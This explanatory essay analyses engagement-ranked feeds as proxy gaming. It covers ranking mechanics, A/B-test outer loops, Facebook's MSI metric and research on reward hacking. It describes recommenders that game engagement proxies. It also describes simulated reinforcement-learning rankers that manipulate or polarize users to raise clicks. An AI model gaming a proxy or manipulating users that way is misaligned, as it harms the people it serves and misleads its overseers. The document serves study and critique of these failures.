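# Engagement-optimizing recommender systems as a case of proxy gaming since 2021

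## How a feed is ranked, and what the 2021 problem list said about it

A recommender system, or ranker for short, is software that chooses which items each user sees and in what order. YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and X use recommender systems to fill their users' feeds, and similar software suggests films on Netflix and products on Amazon. A search engine also ranks items, but it starts from words the user typed. A ranker usually has no query, so it relies on records of what this user and similar users did before.

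Social media companies adopted recommender systems fairly late. Amazon ran a large recommender in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Arvind Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, dates their spread across social media to the 2010s. The older design, the reverse-chronological feed, showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first, without predicting anything. That design works less well as people follow more accounts. Instagram reported that by 2016 its users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds, so the order of the feed determined which 30% they saw.

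Nearly all the large platforms chose to rank first whatever the user would probably engage with. Engagement means recorded user behaviour, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. The companies have larger aims, such as advertising revenue and users who keep coming back, but nobody can trace those outcomes to the choice of one post, whereas a click arrives within seconds and can be tied to a single post. Engagement also brings in money fairly directly. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these numbers represent attention they can sell to advertisers.

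Since 2021, AI safety researchers have cited engagement-ranked feeds as an everyday example of a machine that optimizes something measurable in place of what people value. The same lead author classified the example under different headings in 2021 and 2023, and which heading fits depends on which mechanism does the optimizing.

### From a pool of posts to an ordered list

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed. It first released this version on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), followed by a fuller release on 15 May. The steps X (2026) describes there are similar to those other large platforms use.

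The software starts by gathering candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others come from the whole of X. To find the second kind, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the software picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. This stage is deliberately crude because the model that does the careful ranking is too slow to run on every post. Platforms typically cut the pool to a few hundred posts before using that model. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

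Next, for each remaining post, a neural network of the same general type used in chatbots estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions. The user might like the post, reply to it, repost it, click on it, linger over it or follow its author, but might also mark it "not interested", report it, or mute or block the author. X's engineers removed every hand-written rule about which features of a post matter. The network instead infers from the user's engagement history what holds their attention, such as photos or arguments.

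These predictions are less accurate than the reputation of "the algorithm" suggests. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that the ranker recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Narayanan argues that this is because people "are just not that predictable", and that rankers get their power in the aggregate, where small errors about individuals average out.

The software then combines the fifteen probabilities into one score per post, lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from strangers, and sorts the posts by score. A final filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent material to produce the feed.

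### The value model

The step that turns many predictions into one score is the value model. Its usual form is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of like × P(like)) + (weight of reply × P(reply)) + …

Take two posts and only two behaviours. Post A has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.06 chance of a reply. Post B has a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. (Real probabilities are much smaller.)

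| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a reply counts 10 times a like | Score if both count the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

With a weight of 10 on replies, A ranks above B, 0.70 to 0.30. With equal weights, B ranks above A, 0.21 to 0.16. The order flips at a reply weight of 2. The user and the predictions are the same in both columns, so which post ranks first depends on how many likes someone at the company decided a reply is worth.

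Real weights have been more lopsided than the ones in the table. In the code that Twitter released in 2023, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, according to Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* With those weights, A scores 1.67 and B scores 0.37. Narayanan's companion essay, *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, notes that Twitter also gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback and changed the published weights soon after the release. The 2026 release lists the fifteen actions and explains that blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights. It doesn't give the values, so an outsider who reads all of that code still cannot work out whether A or B would come first.

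*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) proposes choosing a feed's weights by judging each behaviour on three properties: how well it indicates that the user values the item, how hard it is for producers (the people who make posts) to manipulate, and how accurately it can be predicted. A reply does badly if people often reply to posts that annoy them, or if "comment below!" is enough to produce one. In the paper's model, users do best when the weights favour behaviours that reliably indicate value and can be predicted with little error. For producers, resistance to manipulation matters too, and prediction error can help or hurt them. The paper computes weights for Facebook from a dataset of about 70 million shared links. The user-optimal weights delivered more value to users than weights that ignored prediction error, and also reduced misinformation, which they were not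 designed to do. These results come from applying a model to past sharing data, and a live feed could behave differently because producers would respond to the new weights.

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) describes an earlier experiment, run on Twitter with millions of users, that used no hand-set weights. The researchers assumed that a user does not value a tweet on which they click "See less often", and used this to estimate how strongly each other behaviour indicates value. They reasonably declined to judge their method by engagement, because if engagement is not the same as value, a rise in engagement cannot show that a measure of value works.

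### The second optimizer

Most companies do grade by numbers of that sort, though descriptions of "the algorithm" tend to leave this out. When a team proposes a change, such as a new weight, model, or source of candidates, the company runs a randomized test, or A/B test. It shows the changed feed to one random group of users and the old feed to another, then compares the groups. Because chance alone decides who gets which feed, a difference between the groups beyond ordinary noise must come from the change. The company decides whether to ship the change to everyone based on the launch metric, for instance how many users open the app on a given day.

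So two optimizers are at work. The ranker orders posts by predicted engagement, request by request. Around it, the company's testing process tries one version of the ranker after another and keeps those that raise the launch metric. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, a paper from Google about YouTube, wrote this down formally. Let Φ stand for everything that engineers can change, including the definition of the reward on which the ranker trains. Training finds the model parameters θ that minimize a proxy loss L, given Φ:

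θ*(Φ) = arg min L(θ, Φ)

The outer search looks for the Φ whose trained model does best on the online metrics M that the company cares about, its "north star" metrics, within limits such as training cost:

Φ* = arg max M(θ*(Φ))

They add that the two levels may not match, because a model can get better at predicting a badly defined reward while users grow less satisfied. The online test is meant to detect this.

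In early 2021 Facebook trained models on user surveys to recognize posts that were "bad for the world", and found that posts with high reach were more likely to be of this kind. The first model suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often. Facebook used app opens as a launch metric, so it shipped a weaker version.

The length of a test matters as much as the metric. Narayanan considers several reasons a user might quit an app. If the posts are dull, the ranker corrects for it. If two hours of scrolling leave the user feeling bad, an A/B test can detect it, because fewer people in the test group will come back in the following days. If the user concludes after six months that the app has done them no lasting good, hardly any test will detect it, because companies seldom run tests for that long and they make many other changes in the meantime. Facebook did run one long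 test on notifications, and found that sending more of them raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. If the user leaves because of what the app does to democracy, no A/B test can detect it, even in principle, because the control group lives in the same society and is exposed to the same damage.

Until recently, people did the outer search by hand. At YouTube, language-model agents now do much of it. One agent in Wang and colleagues' system runs every five minutes, proposing changes and scoring them on past data. Another runs once a day and chooses which proposals go to live experiments. A third role, the "reward persona", queries the logs for patterns, for example that videos people share may also get more watch time, and rewrites the reward accordingly. YouTube has put several of the agents' changes into production. Other companies have left more of this work to people.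 *MLE Agents* (2026) describes agents that improved a live search ranker, raising search volume by 0.23%, while people kept control of the objective, the final review and the online experiment.

Wang and colleagues call their target "long-term user satisfaction", but their abstract calls it "north star business metrics" and "long-term user engagement". These are three different things. Wang and colleagues concede this when they write that recommender systems have no clear oracle for satisfaction, which engineers can observe only through delayed and noisy behaviour. The outer optimizer therefore also works on a proxy, which is slower and better chosen than a click but still something the company can count.

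### Proxies, preferences and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of a goal that is hard to measure. Exam scores, for example, are a proxy for learning. In a feed, predicted clicks or watch time stand in for some mixture of what users enjoy, what is good for them and what keeps the company in business.

The usual defence of engagement as a proxy relies on revealed preference, the idea that what people do, such as continuing to watch a video, is the best evidence of what they want. But what people do differs often enough to matter from their stated preferences, which are what they say they want when asked. Narayanan imagines a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots because the doctor doesn't look the way she expects, then lingers on an angry video that she later regrets watching. The ranker records the swipe and the time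 she spent on the video, but not her regret.

Companies also train on what users do rather than what they say they like because they have more data on it. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs-up clicks or survey answers because they had orders of magnitude more completed views.

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is better known in a shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." YouTube's ranker before 2012 is an example. It favoured videos with a high clickthrough rate, the share of people shown a video who click on it. Clicks may have been a fair sign of interest before they were used for ranking. Once they decided which videos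 got an audience, misleading and sexualized thumbnails became ubiquitous, and a click came to indicate little more than an effective thumbnail. YouTube switched to expected watch time, which is harder to fake but is also a proxy.

### What the 2021 list says

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt set out a research agenda for making machine learning safe. Feeds come up only in the chapter on alignment, which the paper treats as building systems that represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values. The chapter's four parts discuss how objectives can be hard to specify, hard to optimize or brittle, and can lead to unintended consequences.

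Section 4.1, on specification, argues that systems will optimize what is measurable, and that measurements such as clicks and watch time "often leave out and work against important human values such as wellbeing". Its suggested research directions include aligning particular technologies, "such as recommender systems, with wellbeing goals rather than engagement".

That sentence about wellbeing has four citations, but none is to an experiment that compares an engagement-ranked feed with a different feed and measures how people fare. Ethan Kross and colleagues report in the title of their study that Facebook use "predicts declines in subjective well-being in young adults". They studied the use of Facebook as a whole, so their study cannot separate the effect of ranking by clicks from the effect of being on Facebook. Another citation is to Facebook's own January 2018 announcement of a change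 to its feed, which the problem list also cites as a source for "meaningful experiences" as a human value. The other two are to papers by Jonathan Stray, one of them with four co-authors, on how to align recommender systems with wellbeing and other human values. Most of the evidence on whether feeds harm wellbeing came later.

Section 4.2 argues that short-term and long-term wellbeing often conflict, so anyone who optimizes for wellbeing has to work on long timescales, and this "reduces our ability to test our systems iteratively and rapidly". The section does not mention feeds, but the argument applies to them because companies build feeds through rapid, iterative testing.

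The "Proxy Gaming" passage in section 4.3 does not mention recommender systems. Its examples are a bounty on dead cobras in Delhi that, as the story goes, led people to breed cobras; students who take easy courses to protect their grades; academics who chase citation counts; and a program trained to play a boat-racing game, which scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. In each case, a person or a trained agent collects the reward without doing the job. The passage calls for learned reward functions that hold up when an optimizer searches for their errors, and for monitors that detect when a system behaves strangely.

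The authors return to feeds in section 4.4, on unintended consequences. They write that some platforms maximized clickthrough rates as an approximation to enjoyment and "unintentionally addicted many users and decreased their wellbeing", but they cite no source for this. They also mention feedback loops as a hazard to users of recommender systems, citing work by David Krueger and colleagues on hidden incentives for a system to shift the data it will later receive. The section opens by distinguishing unintended consequences from gaming. An agent may subvert a proxy, but in other situations both the agent and whoever set the proxy end up with an outcome that neither intended. In 2021, then, the authors classed the engagement-ranked feed as an accident rather than as gaming.

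### The 2023 restatement

Two years after the 2021 problem list, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) described proxy gaming to a general audience as one way people might lose control of an AI. In its definition, a system is given an approximate, measurable goal and finds loopholes that let it achieve that goal while completely failing to achieve the real one. Its first example from AI is the feeds of YouTube and Facebook. Time spent on a platform looks like a fair sign that people get value from it, but systems that maximize that time "often select enraging, exaggerated, and addictive content". The paper adds that some people come to hold extreme or conspiratorial beliefs after the software repeatedly suggests certain content to them.

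The proxy and the harm changed along with the heading. The proxy is now time spent, whereas section 4.4 of the older paper used clickthrough. The harm has shifted from addiction and lower wellbeing towards outrage and extremism. The evidence has hardly changed, since the authors cite the same two papers by Stray as in 2021 for the claim about enraging content and give no separate reference for the sentence on extreme beliefs.

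They also quote both wordings of Goodhart's law, and call the short one "overly simplistic". They use the law to connect the feed to their other examples, including the boat race and a piece of American healthcare software that used patients' past medical costs to estimate how sick they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, the software rated a white patient and a considerably sicker Black patient as equally at risk. The boat-racing agent found a loophole through trial and error. In the healthcare case, the mismatch between cost and need was in the records before anyone ran the software, and by their account nothing in the software searched for a loophole. A feed has features of both cases, because watch time was an imperfect sign of value before anyone ranked by it, and two optimizers have been trying to increase it since.

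## What counts as proxy gaming by a recommender

A feed can score well and still serve its users badly, and people tend to call this proxy gaming whatever the cause. There are at least five different causes:

- The measure was a poor guide to what users value from the start.
- The measure is a fair guide for most posts, but the ranker selects the posts for which it is wrong.
- The ranker changes the users, so that they become easier to engage.
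- Creators, meaning the people and organisations who make posts, adapt their posts to the score.
- The company wants engagement itself, and value to users was never the goal.

Proxy gaming means raising a proxy in ways that do not serve, or that damage, the goal it stands for. The definition covers rankers that raise engagement by selecting misleading posts or changing their users, and creators who write for the score. It does not cover a measure that never tracked the goal, which was a bad choice of measure. If the company wants engagement for its own sake, as critics who see revenue as the real goal believe, then engagement is not a proxy, though users may still object to a conflict of interest.

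Better weights help when the measure is poor. They help less when creators game the measure, because creators can adapt to the new weights too, and they don't help when the platform's owner is satisfied with the old weights.

### Four posts

In a simple model, each post has a quality q and a provocation p. Both draw people in, so engagement is q + p. Quality benefits readers and provocation harms them, so a post's value to them is q − p.

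| Post | Quality | Provocation | Engagement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 8 | −4 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

A ranker that sorts by engagement orders the four posts C, B, A, D, whereas sorting by value would give A, D, B, C. The engagement ranker therefore gives the first slot to C, which has the lowest value of the four, −4.

Whether to blame the ranker or the measure depends on how engagement related to value before anyone sorted by it. Across these four posts the correlation between them is −0.78, so a company that had checked would have had no reason to choose engagement. (The covariance of q + p with q − p is the variance of q minus the variance of p. Engagement is a fair sign of value when posts differ more in quality than in provocation. Here they differ more in provocation.)

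But suppose the company chose engagement when its feed showed only posts from friends, and only A and D came from friends. Of those two, A had both more engagement and more value, so engagement was a good proxy. It stopped being a good proxy when the ranker could also pick B and C.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking, the usual name for proxy gaming in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. The definition starts from a base policy, an existing way of choosing actions. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy leads to. Optimizing that proxy counts as hacking if it leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved.

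The old feed of A and D had an average value of 3.5, and the new one opens with a post worth −4, so by this definition the ranker has hacked its proxy. If the old feed had shown all four posts at random, its average value would have been 1. The new feed would still be worse, but engagement would fail the correlation test, so the problem would be a poor measure rather than hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues include that test to exclude cases such as a system told to maximize the exact opposite of the true reward, which would do terribly without hacking anything. The 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues has a looser version of the same condition, that the proxy "initially seems to correlate with the ideal goal".

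The definition is harder to apply to a real platform. It requires choosing an earlier feed as the baseline, and if a company has changed its ranker many times, a critic and a defender could each choose the feed that suits their argument. Nobody has a record of the true reward either.

A program that only sorts a list can still game a proxy, because gaming doesn't require an intention to cheat. The boat-racing program had no such intention either. In both cases, optimization raised the score but produced worse results on the intended goal.

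A large pool of posts makes selection more dangerous. Since q + p equals (q − p) + 2p, engagement in the example is value plus an error of 2p. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses measures that equal a goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare, only a very weak form of Goodhart's law holds. If they follow a power law with a fatter tail than the goal's, a higher score goes with less of the goal among the highest-scoring items. In a feed, that would happen if a few posts were far more provocative than any post is good. A company could find that engagement matches user surveys on ordinary posts and still fill the top of the feed with posts that get high engagement but poor survey ratings.

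One remedy is to penalize a system for straying from the situations that the base policy leads to. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this worked in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-glucose control, and in training a language model. For a feed, it would mean limiting how far a new ranker may depart from the old one.

A's creator then notices that C is getting all the attention and adds 4 points of provocation to A, which raises its engagement from 5 to 9 and lowers its value from 5 to 1. A now takes the first slot. Someone who reads only the first post is better off than before, because A still has a higher value than C. But the total value for someone who reads three posts falls from 2 to −2, and the best post available is now D, with a value of 2.

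The ranker's formula did not change in this episode. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this case in the proxy gaming passage of their 2021 list, where they note that both "optimizers and adversaries" can game a proxy. Gaming by creators is also hard to detect in an A/B test. If a company tries new weights on 1% of its users, few creators will notice, and those who do adapt will publish the same altered posts to both groups.

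### A ranker that changes its users

Engagement can also rise without any change in the posts. If a user started reacting twice as strongly to provocation, so that engagement became q + 2p, C's score would rise from 8 to 14.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it user tampering when a recommender manipulates its users' opinions as part of a policy to maximize long-term engagement. They worry about reinforcement learning in particular because it rewards a program for the later results of its actions. A recommendation today can change a user's interests, the changed interests affect what the user clicks tomorrow, and those clicks are the reward. Any recommender trained this way could learn to change users' interests to get more clicks.

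To decide whether a system does exploit it, they compare its learned policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The system is tampering if the two ever recommend different things. The test is therefore whether the effect on users shaped the policy, so a ranker that changes people by accident is not tampering.

They then built a small simulation. A recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. Each simulated user has a probability of clicking on posts from each source. The "strong left" user, for example, clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Every post from the opposite side makes a left-wing or right-wing user more likely, on average, to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. This rule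 follows research which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can polarize people. The recommender's only input is its record of recommendations and clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total reward that will follow from each action in each situation. They used a simple version instead of the neural-network version that companies use because the simple one provably converges on the best policy, so the recommender would learn to tamper if tampering increased total reward.

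The learned policy for left-wing users had three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session it showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's political leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, and by then the user had become more left-wing. The policy for right-wing users was the same with left and right swapped. Centrists, whose preferences the recommender could not shift, mostly got centrist posts. The same phases appeared with simulated users not used in training.

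Showing a strong-left user opposing posts can increase total clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that each opposing post multiplied the user's probability of clicking a left-wing post by 1.1. Seven of them would raise it from 0.40 to the ceiling of 0.75. The recommender would lose about two clicks on those seven, because each gets 0.1 of a click instead of 0.4. Fifteen left-wing posts at 0.75 would then get about five more clicks than at 0.40.

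But tampering did little better than a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had the highest click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because repeated training runs kept producing the tampering policy although a safer one was available. The result also suggests that a company could rule out tampering with little loss in performance, at least in a setting like this one. The comparison is imperfect because the crude policy also polarizes people a little, since its ten random posts from three sources will include about three from the side the user opposes. The crude policy doesn't count as tampering, though, because it would make the same choices if the posts had no effect on anyone.

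They describe their simulation as highly abstracted, and they wrote the polarization rule into it themselves. It is therefore evidence about what a learner will do if such an effect exists, but not about how large the effect is in people.

An incentive of this kind can matter even if the ranker itself doesn't plan ahead. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), which the 2021 list cites on feedback loops, considers a ranker graded on how accurately it predicts clicks. The ranker can improve its score by predicting better or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. It might get such users by changing its users' interests or by driving away those who are harder to predict. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a system's own behaviour changing the data it later receives.

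"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes whether an incentive is present, whether it is revealed to the learner or hidden from it, and whether the learner pursues it. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed if a capable enough learner would pick the behaviour up, and hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because it has too little data. The incentive to change the audience is normally hidden from a ranker trained only on the next click, since it never connects this week's recommendations with next week's audience.

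Adding an outer loop to training can reveal a recommender's incentive to change its users. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site on which seeing an article raises a user's interest in its topic, and users' loyalty rises or falls with how well the top article suits them. They trained 20 rankers in parallel and, every 10 steps, replaced the worst fifth with altered copies of the best. Rankers trained with this outer loop became accurate sooner than those trained without it, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra drift appeared only in rankers with an accuracy above 60%.

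A company's A/B tests partly resemble that outer loop. Each user normally stays in one group for the whole test, so a version that makes its users more predictable gets credit for the change. But the simulated loop copies entire trained models every few steps, while a company compares a few versions over weeks. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the rankers among different groups of users, so that no ranker would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in two very simple test problems but failed on the simulated news site.

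Tastes also change for good reasons, so a company would need some way to tell which changes to worry about. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating the changes before a new ranker goes live. Their method uses logs of what users saw and chose to train a model of how preferences change, then runs simulated users through the new ranker. It compares the result with "safe shifts", changes that the designers are willing to trust. These could be no change at all, or whatever change would follow from random recommendations, used as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The method measures how well the items a user chose under the new ranker would have suited the same user if their preferences had followed a safe shift.

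An experiment on simulated users compared a reinforcement-learning ranker that maximized long-term engagement with a myopic one that considered only the next choice. The long-term ranker scored higher on engagement, 7.49 to 5.71, because it shifted users' preferences toward ones that produced more engagement. Judged by the preferences users started with, the items they chose were worth about nothing under the long-term ranker (−0.08), compared with 1.99 under the myopic one. The myopic ranker also shifted preferences, but by less and only as a side effect.

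Adding the safe-shift measures to the long-term ranker's objective raised its score on the initial preferences to 6.21 and lowered its engagement to 5.28, which is 30% below the unpenalized version and 8% below the myopic ranker. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that ships changes for gains of a fraction of a percent would be unlikely to agree. They concede that the penalty will also fall on some harmless preference changes, and that they designed the simulated users so that manipulating them would increase engagement.

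### How far ahead deployed rankers look

Most deployed rankers score each post by the predicted response to that post, but several companies have begun to optimize over longer periods. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) combined short-term predictions into lists meant to maximize long-term satisfaction and left fuller reinforcement-learning techniques for later. *RecoMind* (2025) did use reinforcement learning, though it planned only to the end of the session. In a test with 40 million users on a video platform, it raised the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%, compared with a baseline that maximized only the next response.

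Other work optimizes for engagement beyond a single session. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) estimates the long-run value of the relationship between a user and a creator. In late 2024, this raised watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021% on the short-video feed of the Chinese company Kuaishou, which are large gains at the company's scale. In *Impatient Bandits* (2025), Spotify used early listening data to predict which items are "sticky", meaning that people keep returning to them after discovering them. Engineers at Pinterest found it hard to train on long-term retention directly. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), they trained instead on signals that arrive sooner and in much greater numbers, such as whether a recommendation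 leads the user to a run of related pins. A long A/B test showed gains in both engagement and retention.

Some systems now optimize over a session, and others use a proxy to optimize over weeks or months. Those horizons are long enough to create an incentive to change what users want. A system that learns which items precede return visits can act on that incentive without an explicit model of users' opinions. Retention would rise in the same way whether the ranker had found something people love or had made them want it, and none of these results distinguishes the two.

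There is little direct evidence from real platforms. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse* (Rystrøm, 2023) analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 using "Barrier-to-Exit", a measure of how hard it is for a user to change preferences. Among users whose preferences did change, the barrier grew over time. But Amazon's catalogue and customers changed a great deal over those twenty years, and we can't establish from a trend in ratings that the recommender was responsible. Rystrøm also stresses how difficult this is to measure.

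Randomized experiments give firmer results about smaller effects. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a six-week study in which Liang and Willemsen gave Spotify users different starting playlists for exploring new music, and found a lasting effect on their listening profiles. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies a platform's temporary campaign to promote a social good. Users behaved differently during the campaign, the recommender learned from that behaviour and reallocated their feeds among content categories, and they stayed more engaged after the campaign ended. This is a complete feedback loop between users and ranker, but people at the platform started it and the ranker only responded. No experiment has yet shown a deployed ranker accepting a short-term loss in order to change its users for later gain, as the simulated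 one did.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed what its News Feed optimized. The head of News Feed described the aim as a feed more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation (Mosseri 2018, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passive consumption was worse for wellbeing than interacting with others, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Because the company had named a goal beyond engagement, this case is a fair test of the definitions.

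Another of Facebook's motives for the new metric became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to Congress. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people were writing fewer original posts. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on the documents, that staff feared users might eventually leave altogether. Metz reported for CNN Business that Facebook settled on the metric in December 2017 and launched it early the next year.

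The metric, known inside the company as MSI, gave points for interactions:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

A substantial comment earned as many points as thirty likes, whether the commenter was congratulating the author or insulting them. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

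Facebook also used MSI to decide which changes to launch. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, presented Zuckerberg with several fixes. She wrote afterwards that he was open to testing one of them, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Both the ranker and the testing process around it were therefore optimizing for MSI.

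The change worked by the company's own numbers. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but in Facebook's tests in August 2018 the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. But when company data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

MSI was a reasonable measure for at least part of the feed. One memo found that content shared by close connections was more trustworthy and that users found it more meaningful. As in the feed of A and D, interaction and value go together there. MSI worked less well for public content passed along by strangers. Internal researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violence "inordinately prevalent among reshares", and the formula rewarded reshares heavily, so the ranker was selecting posts that scored well on MSI without serving its goal. An employee's note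 in Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users* makes the general point that if problematic content is often more engaging, ranking by engagement risks favouring it.

Creators also adapted, and the documents are more specific about this. In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook official that the most divisive material was going viral. A BuzzFeed post listing things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all the comments had counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

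Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report of April 2019, researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed the change to the algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Similar complaints came from Taiwan and India. The BuzzFeed post and the Polish party's shift are real cases of what the author of A does by adding 4 points of provocation.

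These accounts come from sources with a stake in them. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and politicians who have become more hostile may want to blame an algorithm. The Spanish evidence is also hard to separate from the conflict over Catalan independence, which itself made political debate more heated. Still, the political parties told Facebook that they disliked what they were doing, which people rarely volunteer about a strategy that is working.

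The extra weight Facebook gave the "angry" emoji is weaker evidence of proxy gaming than its fame suggests. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) reported that every emoji reaction counted for five likes and that this pushed provocative posts into people's feeds. Reason (2021) replied that "love" had the same weight and that users clicked it 11 billion times a week, against 429 million for "angry", so "love" added about 25 times as many points. But totals over all of Facebook don't show what happened to news and politics, where the anger was concentrated. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) reported NewsWhip data showing that "angry" was the dominant reaction on many publishers' pages, and that Fox News drew nearly twice as many angry reactions as any other publisher.

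None of this shows that Facebook's ranker changed its users in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense. Users may well have become angrier, but the documents that reached the press describe what the ranker selected and what creators produced.

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Colleagues later focused on a part of the formula that promoted a post if people further down the chain of reshares were likely to share or comment on it. Tests showed that weakening this part for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. The proposal to go further was one of those Stepanov took to Zuckerberg.

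The company also cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, after which users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Lowering the scores of harmful posts had worked less well because the metric's error was fat-tailed, and some of these posts scored so high that they stayed near the top even after the cut. The titles of other internal documents in Gizmodo's directory, including one on filtering "engagement-bait, bullying, and excessive comments" out of the metric, suggest that staff kept patching it as people found new ways to score.

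In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics the downsides of relying on engagement had outweighed the benefits. The announcement came almost a year and a half after Zuckerberg's refusal.

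During those sixteen months, it is hard to separate what the company wanted from the proxy it was optimizing. Zuckerberg knew by April 2020 that the metric was promoting harmful posts, and he would accept a fix only if it didn't hurt the metric. If the goal was wellbeing, he was protecting a proxy that no longer served it. If the goal was to stop the decline in engagement, MSI was working as intended and nobody had gamed it. The documents support both motives, and the company may not have had to choose between them until the proposed fixes reached Zuckerberg.

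Facebook disputed the Journal's account of its motives. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is surely right, but the internal researchers had claimed only that the change gave publishers and parties a reason to post angrier material. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, the company's reply to the whole series, Clegg (2021) called it "just plain false" that Facebook ignored inconvenient research, and argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. He didn't mention the points, the reshares or the political parties. Backstrom came closer to conceding the point when he told the Journal, "Like any optimization, there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited".

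## Stated preferences as the target

In 2018 Facebook's usage figures improved while many users told the company that their feeds had got worse. One remedy is to rank posts by users' stated preferences. Whether that would help depends on how poorly people's behaviour reflects what they want, and on whether their answers reflect it any better.

### From behaviour to preference

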